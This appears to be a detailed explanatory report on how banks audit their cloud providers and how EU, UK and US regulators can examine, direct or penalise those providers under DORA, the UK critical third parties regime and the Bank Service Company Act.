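To test privileged access, for example, an auditor could start with the provider's rule that employees lose this access when they change jobs. The auditor would ask for a list of everyone who changed jobs in the past six months, pick thirty names, and compare the date each person moved with the date their access ended. If four people had kept their access for weeks, the auditor would ask whether they had used it and why nobody had noticed.

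When the fieldwork ends, the members share the findings, and each bank has to work out what they mean for its own systems. Late removal of access, for example, might be a serious problem for a bank that processes payments on the service but a minor one for a bank that only hosts its public website there. Hepp described the aim as reasonably satisfying the members' individual risk assessments. A bank that is not satisfied can ask the provider for a repair date, add its own protections, or use its individual right to audit further. According to Jones Day, the ECB also recommends that banks negotiate a right to have weaknesses repaired, which is not among DORA's mandatory clauses.

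Outsiders learn very little about the findings. AWS announced that it had "successfully" completed the 2024 audit, which shows only that the audit ended. The same post quotes the CCAG's coordinators praising AWS's "exceptional collaboration" and "outstanding technical leadership". Such praise is a little surprising from auditors, though it may be ordinary courtesy after a long project. Readers cannot tell from it how many weaknesses the audit found.

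### What the ECB's outsourcing data show

Every year since 2022, the ECB has collected registers of outsourcing contracts from the banks it supervises directly. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 banks at the end of 2022. They had 59,007 active contracts, of which 29,022 covered critical functions. The banks judged that 3,507 of those critical contracts, or 12%, did not comply with the EBA's outsourcing guidelines. Of these, 2,123 had not been audited in the previous three years, and 741 had not had a risk assessment.

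These are poor results for contracts that banks regard as critical. The ECB warned in its original analysis that the true share of non-compliant contracts might be higher, since the figures came from the banks' own assessments. In a later commentary, it concluded that banks must improve how they manage outsourcing risk.

But the data do not show that 12% of cloud contracts lack an audit clause. Only about 15% of all the contracts in the register used cloud technology. A contract could also fail to comply with the guidelines for reasons unrelated to auditing, and the ECB noted that the causes could not be determined from the register. Only 10,427 of the critical contracts, a little over a third, were with companies outside the bank's own group, so many of the unaudited contracts may be with a sister company that runs the bank's computers. The bank has other ways to find out what is going on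 there.

The audit figures are also incomplete and could understate the problem. The 2,123 unaudited contracts make up about 7% of all critical contracts, but the ECB published no audit figure for the 25,515 that the banks considered compliant. A bank could have counted a contract as compliant even if nobody had ever used its audit clause. The figures also do not separate contracts that a bank has never audited from those it last audited four years ago.

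The following year's analysis, the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), uses data from the end of 2023. The non-compliant share of critical contracts fell by about two percentage points to 9.9%. Among the contracts still non-compliant, however, the share with no audit in the past three years rose, possibly because banks fixed the easy contracts first and left the neglected ones. Cloud services had grown to about a fifth of all contracts.

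Both datasets date from before DORA, when the audit right rested on the EBA's guidelines, so they cannot show whether a binding regulation has changed how banks behave. They also leave out insurers, investment firms and smaller banks that national authorities supervise.

### What supervisors have said since then

While analyzing the registers, the ECB was also drafting a guide on cloud outsourcing. *Template for comments*, AWS's response to the consultation on the 2024 draft, quotes the ECB as writing that most banks "rely solely on the CSP's statements and third-party certifications" (a CSP is a cloud service provider). The draft added that banks often lacked first-hand knowledge of a provider's premises, systems and subcontractors, because many providers did not supply enough detail.

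AWS asked the ECB to delete the passage. It called the complaint about insufficient detail "unfounded" and pointed to its public documentation and its certification reports from independent auditors. It also argued that DORA allows the Lead Overseer, the EU authority that oversees a critical provider, to rely on such certifications, so they should be useful to banks too.

That last argument is reasonable, but the ECB objected to banks that use only certifications, and AWS offered no evidence that banks do more than that. The ECB gave no numbers, which makes its claim harder to assess. Still, it inspects these banks and reads their audit plans, so its impression deserves more weight than a provider's.

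The ECB's (2025) final guide, published on 16 July 2025, is not legally binding, but it explains how the ECB expects banks to meet DORA's requirements. According to Jones Day, a bank's internal auditors should regularly review how well the provider manages risk and cannot rely solely on certifications or SOC reports. Banks should also use monitoring tools that are independent of the provider and keep enough expertise in-house to interpret the results.

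The advice about independent tools affects products such as Google's Access Transparency, which lets a customer read logs of what Google's staff have done with its data. According to Google Cloud, each entry records the resource, the time, the reason for the action and details such as the employee's location. These logs are more useful than an annual audit for noticing a recent unusual event. But Google produces them, so the customer has to trust Google to record everything. AWS objected in its comments to any suggestion that a provider might manipulate monitoring tools, calling it unsubstantiated. Even a customer who doesn't suspect fraud could want a second source, though, because a logging system can also miss things by mistake.

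Supervisors have begun inspecting banks on site to check how they apply DORA, in countries including Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece, according to KPMG. It found these inspections more demanding than earlier technology inspections and more concerned with whether a bank's arrangements work in practice. According to Management Solutions, the ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 include a campaign of inspections on third-party risk and a closer study of banks' dependence on cloud services. Inspectors report their findings to the banks in confidence, so any aggregate results the ECB publishes from the campaign would be the first good evidence of whether banks use their DORA audit rights.

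### Do the rights exist mainly on paper?

The ECB's draft supports the main criticism of this arrangement, that banks hold strong rights but seldom use them in depth. Banks also have reasons to avoid audits. A certification report costs a bank almost nothing, while an audit costs money, takes up the time of scarce specialists, and may uncover a problem that the bank then has to explain to its supervisor.

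Some people in the industry complain of the opposite problem. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026), from a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, describes bank teams repeatedly asking the same questions about the same cloud controls, which it says causes delay and fatigue without any meaningful gain in safety. FINOS is promoting its own standard as the remedy, so it has a reason to stress the waste. But both complaints can be true, because a bank can put a great deal of effort into questionnaires without ever testing a control at the provider.

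Pooled audits are the best answer to the criticism. The 2023 audit was the CCAG's fifth annual audit of AWS. The group completed another in 2024 and had started the next when AWS announced the result. So, at least for this group's members, someone tests the provider every year. The audits also seem to involve real work, including samples, interviews and visits, but it is harder to judge how deep they go. AWS told the ECB that it operates thousands of controls, so even a strong team would have to leave most untested in any one year. And without a membership figure, nobody outside the group can tell what share of Europe's banks it covers.

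Supervisors' inspections are a weaker check, because a supervisor inspecting a bank sees the bank's files on the provider, not the provider's machines. Inspections can still encourage banks to use their audit rights, since an inspector may ask to see the last three audits of a critical cloud service. The contracts also allow supervisors to examine the provider directly. Microsoft's Amendment gives regulators an "unrestricted right to examine or audit", with access to premises and staff. No published figures show how often supervisors have used such clauses.

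Defenders of the rights can also argue that a credible threat of an audit improves a provider's conduct even if few audits take place. A provider that doesn't know which accounts an auditor will sample has to keep all of them in order and have evidence ready. AWS has a security assurance team that customers can contact about audits. The effect on conduct is plausible, and it would also benefit customers without audit rights, including any AI developer on the same machines, because a hyperscaler runs much the same systems for everyone.

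The contract terms weaken the threat, though, because the provider learns the date and scope in advance and can tidy up the area concerned. It also knows that a dissatisfied bank would find it hard to leave. The ECB reported in *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move to another provider. Nearly all of those would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

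Under Microsoft's termination clause, a bank may end a service without penalty if it can show weaknesses in how Microsoft manages and secures its data. But any commitment the bank has made to spend a certain amount on Microsoft's online services survives, and the two sides move it to other Microsoft services. A bank that left one Azure service over a security failure could therefore still owe Microsoft the same amount.

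Nobody has published evidence measuring how audits affect security. The EU's financial supervisory authorities released their first report on incidents under DORA in June 2026, and according to Pillsbury (2026), third parties caused nearly a third of the major incidents. That explains why supervisors care about providers, but it doesn't show whether the providers that banks audit have fewer incidents than those they don't. The CCAG could help by publishing how many serious weaknesses it finds each year and how long providers take to repair them, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

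## What can EU regulators demand from cloud providers directly?

A bank that audits its cloud provider sees only the services it buys, so DORA lets three EU authorities examine the most important providers themselves. These European supervisory authorities (ESAs) are the EBA for banks, EIOPA for insurers and ESMA for securities markets. They can demand documents, question a provider's representatives and enter its data centers. They can fine a provider daily for refusing these demands, but not for leaving a security weakness unrepaired.

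### Why contract rights were not enough

Suppose 300 banks each decide they could survive a two-day outage at their cloud provider because another bank could handle their urgent payments. If all 300 use the same provider, none of these plans will work. Each bank could audit the provider thoroughly and never discover this, because the problem lies in the other banks' contracts, not in the provider's systems.

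Hiring a second provider doesn't always help. Huertas and Schmidt, in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, warn that providers often depend on the same data center and telecom companies. If a bank splits its systems between two clouds, both may rent space in the same building.

DORA's recitals give two further reasons for direct oversight. Earlier EU outsourcing guidelines did not adequately address the whole sector's reliance on a few providers, and national supervisors lacked the tools to study it. If each supervisor had audited the same hyperscaler separately, the provider would have faced many overlapping inspections, and no authority would have had a complete picture.

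Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and about a third of them affected more than one country, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Only 10% concerned cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Most reported incidents were therefore breakdowns rather than attacks, although the figures exclude thefts that nobody has noticed.

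### How a provider gets onto the list

Every financial firm has to keep a register of its contracts for ICT services. The ESAs use these registers to find the providers on which the sector depends most, and then assess each candidate with the national authorities, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. Article 31 of DORA requires them to consider four things:

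- how badly a large-scale failure at the provider would affect financial services, given the number of firms it serves and their total assets;
- how important those firms are, including how many of them count officially as systemically important;
- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, either directly or through a subcontractor;
- how hard the provider would be to replace, whether because there are few alternatives or because moving would be costly or risky.

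Because indirect reliance counts, a hyperscaler can't avoid designation by selling to banks through smaller software companies. Dividing its business among subsidiaries doesn't help either, because the ESAs consider the services of a provider's whole corporate group. But all four criteria measure how much the financial sector depends on the provider, so a company that stored the weights of every frontier model and had no financial customers would not qualify.

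DORA exempts some providers, including financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group, and the payment networks that central banks already oversee.

A provider that the ESAs consider critical has six weeks to submit its objections. If they still designate it a critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP), oversight must begin within a month of the final notice, and the provider must tell its financial customers. A CTPP from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, because EU financial firms may not otherwise use its services. It does not have to move its data or machines into the EU.

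The ESAs published their first list, of 19 providers, on 18 November 2025. Huertas and Schmidt reproduce the list by legal entity. The providers fall roughly into five groups.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Oracle Nederland B.V., IBM, SAP SE |
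| IT consulting and outsourcing | Accenture plc, Capgemini SE, Kyndryl Inc., NTT DATA Inc., Tata Consultancy Services Limited |
| Telecommunications | Colt Technology Services, Deutsche Telekom AG, Orange SA |
| Data center space | Equinix (EMEA) B.V., InterXion HeadQuarters B.V. |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg L.P., Fidelity National Information Services, Inc. (FIS), LSEG Data and Risk Limited |

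The ESAs designated regional subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the parent companies of some other groups, such as Accenture and SAP. This difference could affect the size of a fine.

### Who examines the provider

Each CTPP's Lead Overseer is the ESA responsible for the largest share of its financial customers, measured by total assets. If the banks that use a provider have assets of €20 trillion, the insurers €5 trillion and the investment firms €3 trillion, the EBA takes the role.

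The Lead Overseer works with a joint examination team of staff from the ESAs and from the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. Authorities responsible for general cybersecurity may also send staff. The three ESAs have merged their oversight staff into a single directorate, according to the ESAs' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025). This seems sensible, since few people know how to examine a hyperscaler and the ESAs would otherwise have competed to hire them. The CTPPs pay the full cost of oversight through fees linked to their turnover.

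Every year the Lead Overseer assesses the risks at each provider and writes a plan of the main examinations. Under Article 33, the assessment covers data confidentiality, the physical security of data centers, incident handling, system testing, and how easily customers can switch to another provider. The Lead Overseer focuses on services that support critical or important functions but can examine others where necessary.

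The provider sees a draft of the plan and has 15 days to explain how it might affect customers outside finance. National authorities may then take measures concerning the provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. This prevents the duplication that lawmakers feared, but it also stops a national supervisor that is worried about a hyperscaler from acting alone.

### What the examiners can demand

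The mildest tool is a "simple request" for information under Article 37. The provider doesn't have to answer, and the Lead Overseer must say so in the request, but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. To compel an answer, the Lead Overseer can demand the information by formal decision. The provider must then comply or face a fine, though it can challenge the decision before the ESAs' Board of Appeal and the EU's Court of Justice. The Lead Overseer can ask for contracts, internal policies, security audit reports, incident reports and details of subcontractors, only some of which a bank would normally see.

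A general investigation under Article 38 goes further by letting examiners study and copy records and data in any form, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. Examiners can also interview anyone else who agrees to talk, such as a former engineer.

Article 39 also lets examiners enter business premises and seal rooms or records during an inspection. Inspections cover all systems, networks and devices "used for, or contributing to" services for financial firms, so examiners could look at the virtualization layer beneath a bank's machines, including the list of people who can log in to it.

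The Lead Overseer normally gives reasonable notice of an inspection, but it can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. Banks cannot do this because they have to arrange their audits with the provider. The annual plan reveals the main topics in advance, though, so an unannounced inspection may be only a partial surprise.

Like banks' audits, these inspections could benefit the provider's other customers. But the ESAs' guide excludes issues that concern services to customers outside DORA. If examiners noticed poor controls on a cluster of AI chips that no financial firm used, they would have no mandate to pursue it.

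DORA does not stop the Lead Overseer from relying heavily on certifications and on audit reports that the provider supplies, so the powers in Articles 37 to 39 do not guarantee that anyone tests a control directly.

### Sites outside the EU

Hyperscalers develop and manage much of their technology in the United States, where the Lead Overseer's powers are considerably weaker. Under Article 36, the Lead Overseer must first try to work through the provider's EU subsidiary and EU premises. If that isn't enough, it can inspect a site outside the EU, but only if the visit is necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The provider must also consent, and the host country's authority must have been notified and not objected.

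Even with consent, the Lead Overseer cannot use all its powers abroad.

| Power | Inside the EU | Outside the EU, with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Require information | Yes | Yes |
| Examine and copy records | Yes | Yes |
| Interview people who agree | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes |
| Summon the provider's representatives | Yes | No |
| Request telephone and data traffic records | Yes | No |
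| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

If the provider or the host country refuses, the Lead Overseer must work from the documents it has. It must record what it could not check, and it takes the gap into account in its recommendations. A fine for withholding consent would be hard to justify, since consent would mean little if refusing it were punishable.

The provider's contracts with banks may give it another reason to agree to inspections abroad. Article 30 requires those contracts to oblige the provider to cooperate fully with the Lead Overseer's on-site inspections, and it makes no exception for sites abroad. A bank could argue that a refusal breaches its contract, but the provider would reply that DORA lets it refuse.

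The ESAs can make such visits easier through cooperation agreements with foreign authorities, after checking that those authorities protect confidential information well enough. In September 2026, EIOPA's *DORA oversight* page listed only UK authorities as having passed this check. The ESAs signed a memorandum with them in January 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The UK also oversees providers directly and had designated nine by November 2026 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

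No American authority was on EIOPA's list. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the Dora list includes some EU subsidiaries. That concern seems justified, because an EU subsidiary can produce contracts and open its own data centers to inspectors, but it may not control the engineers who write the virtualization software or the systems that grant them access.

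### What a refusal costs

Article 35 provides for periodic penalty payments, which are fines that build up daily until the provider complies. They apply if the provider:

- fails to supply information that the Lead Overseer has required;
- obstructs an investigation or inspection;
- fails to report on what it has done about earlier recommendations.

The Lead Overseer cannot fine a provider for failing to follow its recommendations. It can fine one that refuses to report whether it has repaired a weakness, but not one that truthfully reports that it hasn't. The fines therefore help the Lead Overseer find problems but don't directly make providers fix them.

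The Lead Overseer must give the provider at least 30 days to comply and must hear its side before imposing a fine. It must then impose one, but has discretion over the amount. It considers how serious the failure is, how long it has lasted, whether it was deliberate, and how cooperative the provider is. It must also publish the fine, unless doing so would seriously disrupt financial markets or cause disproportionate damage.

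The daily fine is capped at 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, and it can run for at most six months. The maximum total is therefore about half a percent of that year's turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €100 billion takes in about €274 million a day, so it could be fined up to about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

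A provider determined to hide something serious might still choose to pay a fine that large, since it would know the maximum in advance. Article 35 does not specify whether the Lead Overseer could impose another six months of fines for the same refusal.

The maximum fine could be much lower for a regional subsidiary. Article 35 refers to the turnover "of the critical ICT third-party service provider" and does not mention its group. On a literal reading, a fine on Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl would depend on that company's own worldwide turnover, not Amazon's. For a subsidiary with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in total.

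The fine should arguably be based on the whole group's turnover. Under Article 31, the ESAs judge how critical a provider is from the services of its entire group, and it would be odd to calculate the fine on a different basis. According to DORA's recitals, non-EU providers need an EU subsidiary partly so that the ESAs can enforce fines against them. This suggests that lawmakers meant to base the fine on the foreign company's turnover and collect it through the subsidiary.

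The literal reading is probably stronger, though. Article 31 has an express rule about groups and Article 35 doesn't, and courts tend to be reluctant to increase a fine based on what a law only implies. Unless a court decides otherwise, the ESAs cannot safely assume they can fine a hyperscaler based on its parent's revenue.

### When the provider won't repair a weakness

If an inspection finds that a hyperscaler's engineers can log in to the virtualization layer with only a password, the Lead Overseer might recommend requiring them to use hardware security keys. It has three months after the inspection to adopt its recommendations, and must first give the provider 30 days to show how the change would affect customers outside finance.

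Recommendations can cover technical measures, such as encryption and software updates, and the terms on which the provider sells its services. Regulators can also recommend that a provider not hire a particular subcontractor from outside the EU for critical or important functions, if this would create a clear and serious risk.

Under Article 42, the provider then has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't. If it doesn't reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer must normally name it publicly and describe the type of non-compliance. Many providers would probably rather follow the recommendation than be named, because being named would worry all their customers, not just the banks, and competitors would be quick to mention it.

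If the provider still refuses, national authorities, or the ECB for the largest banks, tell the provider's financial customers about the risk, and each firm must take it into account. A bank might respond by encrypting its data with keys that the provider doesn't hold, or by moving its most sensitive systems. If the authority thinks a bank has done too little, it warns that it may issue an order within 60 days unless the bank makes suitable contractual arrangements.

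As a last resort, the national authority can order the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the risk has been addressed. Where necessary, it can make the bank end the contract. The Lead Overseer cannot issue such an order, and it cannot order the provider to stop serving banks. If national authorities respond inconsistently to a risk that affects much of the sector, the Lead Overseer can send them a non-binding, non-public opinion.

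If each step took its full time, about seven months would pass between the end of the inspection and the order. The bank would then get more time to carry out its exit plan. That pace may suit a dispute about backup systems, but it is very slow for a login weakness that an attacker could exploit at any time.

The authority also has to consider whether suspension would endanger the bank's own operations. It often would if the service runs a large bank's payment system, since the ECB found most outsourced critical functions difficult or impossible to move. So a hyperscaler can reasonably doubt that an authority would ever order dozens of banks to leave it at once. An order to suspend a single service that the banks could manage without is more believable. But the provider can't be sure how far an authority would go after a serious breach, and it could lose a lot of revenue.

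### The record so far

As of September 2026, ten months after the first designations, EIOPA's oversight page showed no inspection results, recommendations or fines. The ESAs don't have to publish a recommendation that the provider accepts, so they could be overseeing providers successfully with little public record of it. They must report every year to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission on how the system is working, and those reports may eventually give more detail.

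The ESAs must update the list of CTPPs every year. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter. Marc Andries, the ESAs' joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, and Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list.

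An AI developer, like any other provider, can apply for designation rather than wait for the ESAs to choose it. It must pay a €50,000 fee and submit a reasoned application, and the ESAs must answer within six months. They apply the usual criteria, so the developer would need to show that financial firms depend heavily on it. Designation might reassure banks that are nervous about building important services on its models.

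It would do less to help the AI developer check on its own cloud provider. The Lead Overseer could demand the AI developer's contract with a hyperscaler and recommend changes to the arrangement, which might give the AI developer more bargaining power in the next negotiation. But DORA would give the AI developer no right to enter the hyperscaler's data centers or to read what the examiners found there.

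## How do UK and US regulators reach banks' cloud providers?

UK regulators can order a major cloud provider to fix a security weakness, but they cannot fine a provider that refuses. The EU's Lead Overseer cannot issue such an order. US bank regulators use a much older law, which lets them examine many of the services that outside companies provide to banks without first putting the company on a list. The US law is especially relevant to hyperscalers because these companies develop much of their technology in the United States, where the EU's powers are weakest.

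### How the UK regime began

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. It began monitoring firms' reliance on shared suppliers in 2017 and paid particular attention to cloud providers from 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers more directly.

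Part of the problem was that the shared responsibility model deals with one customer at a time. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) explains that the model does not account for the combined effect when a provider fails many customers at once.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the new powers by adding a chapter to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the main UK statute on financial regulation. The Treasury may designate a provider as a critical third party (CTP) if it believes that a failure or disruption of the provider's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and types of firms that use them. The provider doesn't have to be a technology company, so a firm that transports banknotes could qualify in principle.

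The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee CTPs together. The FCA regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. The three regulators received 62 responses to their draft rules, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). Providers wanted the regulators to rely as much as possible on existing certifications and internal tests, while financial firms wanted providers to be more accountable and to share more information.

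The final rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a provider only once the Treasury has designated it, and the Treasury designated none for 18 months. In October 2025 a cloud outage affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Three months later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major cloud and AI providers by the end of 2026.

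### The first designations

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

These were the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector, according to a Treasury letter quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The letter adds that designation as a CTP implies no judgment about the quality or security of a provider's services.

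In November the Treasury designated five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, Wraight reported. That made nine, compared with 19 in the EU. The Treasury intends to keep the number small, and UK regulators have also had less information. EU financial firms already keep registers of all their technology contracts, but UK firms won't have to submit registers of their important suppliers until 18 March 2027. The FCA expects those registers to help it find more candidates for designation.

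The EU requires a foreign provider to set up a local subsidiary, but the UK requires only a contact person and a UK address where regulators can serve documents. The UK rules cover services to UK firms wherever the provider runs them, including services to London banks from a data center in Virginia.

The regulators have not yet decided who should pay for this work. On 24 November 2026 they were seeking views on how to recover the cost of oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). In the EU, the designated providers already pay for oversight.

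### What a designated provider must do

Six "Fundamental Rules" require a CTP to act with integrity, take due care, be prudent, manage its risks effectively, organize its affairs responsibly, and be open with its regulators. The duty of openness covers everything the provider sells to UK financial firms. The other five rules apply only to "systemic third party services", meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system.

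Eight more detailed requirements also apply to systemic services. In outline, the provider must:

- give named staff clear responsibility for the service and for contact with regulators;
- identify and manage risks to the service;
- check the suppliers on which the service depends;
- protect its technology against failures and attacks;
- assess significant changes before making them;
- map the people, systems and suppliers that the service needs;
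- prepare for incidents, and set the maximum disruption it would tolerate;
- plan how customers could leave and recover their data.

These requirements are broad enough to cover confidentiality. A provider that let too many engineers log in to its virtualization layer would probably breach the technology requirement, even if the service never went down. But the regime's stated aim is to limit the effects of failure and disruption, so regulators may well spend more time on outages than on confidentiality.

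To show that it complies, a CTP must send the regulators an interim self-assessment within three months of designation (by mid-October 2026 for the first four providers), then one every year. The Bank of England warns providers against an excessive "good news culture" in these documents. It also wants them to include combined data on near misses, which reveal weaknesses that haven't yet caused serious harm.

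The provider must also test whether it can keep each systemic service running in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as a power failure, a ransomware attack or sabotage by an insider. It must run the first tests within a year of designation and should run at least one every year after that. It must also rehearse its response to an incident with a representative sample of its financial customers, first within that same year and then at least every two years.

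A scenario test assumes that the disruption has already happened, so it shows how quickly a provider can restore a payment service but very little about how hard it is to break in.

Certification reports may support a self-assessment, but the regulators don't accept them as complete evidence. They argue that such reports tend to confirm that a control exists, not that it works. This criticism doesn't quite hold for SOC 2 Type 2 reports, which do cover whether controls work. The regulators' stronger objection is that a report may not show how a provider would cope with a particular crisis.

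### When a provider must report an incident

A CTP must report an event that seriously disrupts a systemic service. It must also report an attack on its own operations that may seriously harm the confidentiality of client firms' data, even if the service keeps running. Such attacks include copying encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it years later.

The provider must send the first report to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable. The report describes what happened, when the provider detected it, which services and regions it affected, and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then sends updates where necessary, followed by a final report.

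The duty to warn protects only financial firms. If an intruder in a hyperscaler's systems reached both a bank's customer records and an AI developer's model weights, these rules would require the hyperscaler to warn the bank but not the AI developer, which would have to rely on its own contract.

### What client firms gain, and what they don't

Banks and other client firms get more information than before. A CTP must give them the results of the required tests, the maximum disruption it would tolerate for each systemic service they use, and its annual self-assessment. It may remove passages meant only for the regulators, as long as firms still learn enough to manage their risks. The regulators also expect "transparency by default", which could include a summary of important findings from an independent review, though the CTP writes that summary itself.

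Most client firms probably won't see a self-assessment from the first four providers until the second half of 2027, because the interim self-assessment goes only to the regulators.

The UK critical third parties regime gives client firms no new right to audit a provider. It also leaves their responsibilities unchanged, so a bank must still manage its own cloud risks. In Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*, Angus McFadyen, who advises financial firms on technology contracts, says that firms "will still need to negotiate contracts in the normal way".

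The 2000 Act also excludes the usual route for private persons to claim damages for a breach of regulators' rules. If a CTP neglected its testing and a bank lost money as a result, the bank would have to sue under its contract or on another legal ground.

### What UK regulators can demand and order

The regulators can require information and documents from a CTP and from companies and people connected with it, including its parent company and other members of its group. They could therefore ask Amazon's American parent company for records that Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL does not hold. But enforcing the demand in the United States would be harder, and the rules themselves bind only the designated company.

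UK regulators can also commission a report from a skilled person, an independent expert whom they appoint or tell the provider to appoint. Such a review doesn't imply wrongdoing. If they suspect a breach, they can appoint investigators and, with a warrant, enter premises, though a UK warrant would not let them enter a data center in Virginia.

The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) describes the yearly cycle that will make up most oversight. The regulators meet internally to discuss the main risks at each provider, then write to the provider about what it needs to fix. They expect its senior decision-makers to reply with a plan. During the rest of the year, the regulators meet the provider's staff, read test results and sometimes examine one subject in depth. They will go on site only when they think it necessary or helpful.

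The regulators' strongest tool is the power to direct a critical third party (CTP), in writing, to do or stop doing something if this seems necessary or expedient for the regulator's objectives. The provider can challenge the direction before a tribunal, but the regulator can give the direction immediate effect if it reasonably considers that necessary.

If a cloud provider's engineers could log in to the virtualization layer with only a password, a UK regulator could direct the provider to require hardware security keys by a set date. The EU's Lead Overseer could only recommend the change. The UK route is much faster and, like an EU inspection, could also benefit customers outside finance.

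A direction could also harm those other customers. If a regulator gives one in order to reduce a threat to the financial system, the CTP is not liable for damages over what it does to comply, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. An AI developer whose service went down because a regulator ordered a shutdown might therefore have no claim against the CTP under UK law.

### Can UK regulators fine a provider?

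UK regulators can't fine cloud providers under the critical third parties regime, because the relevant chapter of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 contains no power to impose a financial penalty. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) lists only two sanctions, public censure and restrictions on services. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* page links to an enforcement policy with "Financial penalties" in its title, but a policy can't create a power that the statute doesn't give. A court could probably still punish a provider that defied a formal demand for information, since the Act lets courts treat such defiance as contempt.

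Public censure would embarrass a provider in front of all its customers, but restrictions could do it more harm. The regulators can stop a CTP from serving financial firms, forbid firms from using it, or attach conditions to its services. For example, they could bar a provider from taking on new banking customers for one storage service until it had fixed the service's access controls.

The regulators may restrict services only if this will not threaten financial stability or confidence. That condition rules out a complete ban, the heaviest sanction, in the cases where it would be most powerful. As with the EU's suspension orders, a narrow restriction is a much more credible threat, and the law allows a different restriction for each service.

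As of early December 2026, the regime had been operating for less than five months, too short a time to judge how the regulators will use these powers. Morrison Foerster wrote in July that the regulators had promised a "proportionate" approach but that it was unclear what this would mean.

### The US law on bank service companies

In the US, regulators' authority over a provider depends on the work it does for a bank, not on how important the provider is. Congress passed what is now the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were beginning to share the cost of computers. If a bank pays an outside company to perform certain services, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. That regulator is the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, depending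 on the bank.

The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. No government body has to designate the provider, so a small software company with one bank customer can be examined.

The Act covers tasks such as sorting checks, calculating interest and preparing statements, and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Software that runs a bank's accounts easily fits this description. A provider that only rents out virtual machines could argue that the bank performs the functions itself, on rented equipment. Regulators have read the Act broadly, to include data processing and other technology services. A narrow reading would let banks avoid scrutiny just by moving their systems to a provider's data center.

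The authority covers only what a provider does for banks. Like the EU regime, it therefore offers no obvious basis for inspecting a cluster of AI chips that no bank uses. But an AI developer could itself become subject to the Act if a bank paid it to process transactions or keep records.

### The 2019 examination of Amazon

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that the Federal Reserve had examined Amazon's cloud business that April. According to the newspaper, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia and asked about backup systems and the ability to withstand failures. An Amazon employee accompanied them, and the examiners could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but not take any away.

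The visit shows that a US regulator could get inside a large cloud provider without a new law. But examiners who can't keep documents will find it hard to compare them with other evidence later or show them to a specialist who wasn't on the visit. The account comes from unnamed people, and the Federal Reserve did not publish its findings, so outsiders can't tell how much the examiners tested or whether they found anything wrong.

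### What US banks learn from an examination

US regulators coordinate their work on technology providers through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. Under guidelines the agencies issued in 2012, they examine a provider and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Banks that had a contract with the provider at the time of the examination can get the open part of the report. They normally have to ask for it, but regulators send it automatically if the rating is poor. A separate confidential part stays with the regulators.

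Such a report has a clear advantage over a SOC 2 report because the provider did not choose the examiner, so a client bank may learn about weaknesses that the provider would have preferred not to disclose. But the bank has to keep the report confidential. A bank that is still choosing a provider can't get a copy, and neither can an AI developer, even if it rents machines in the same building.

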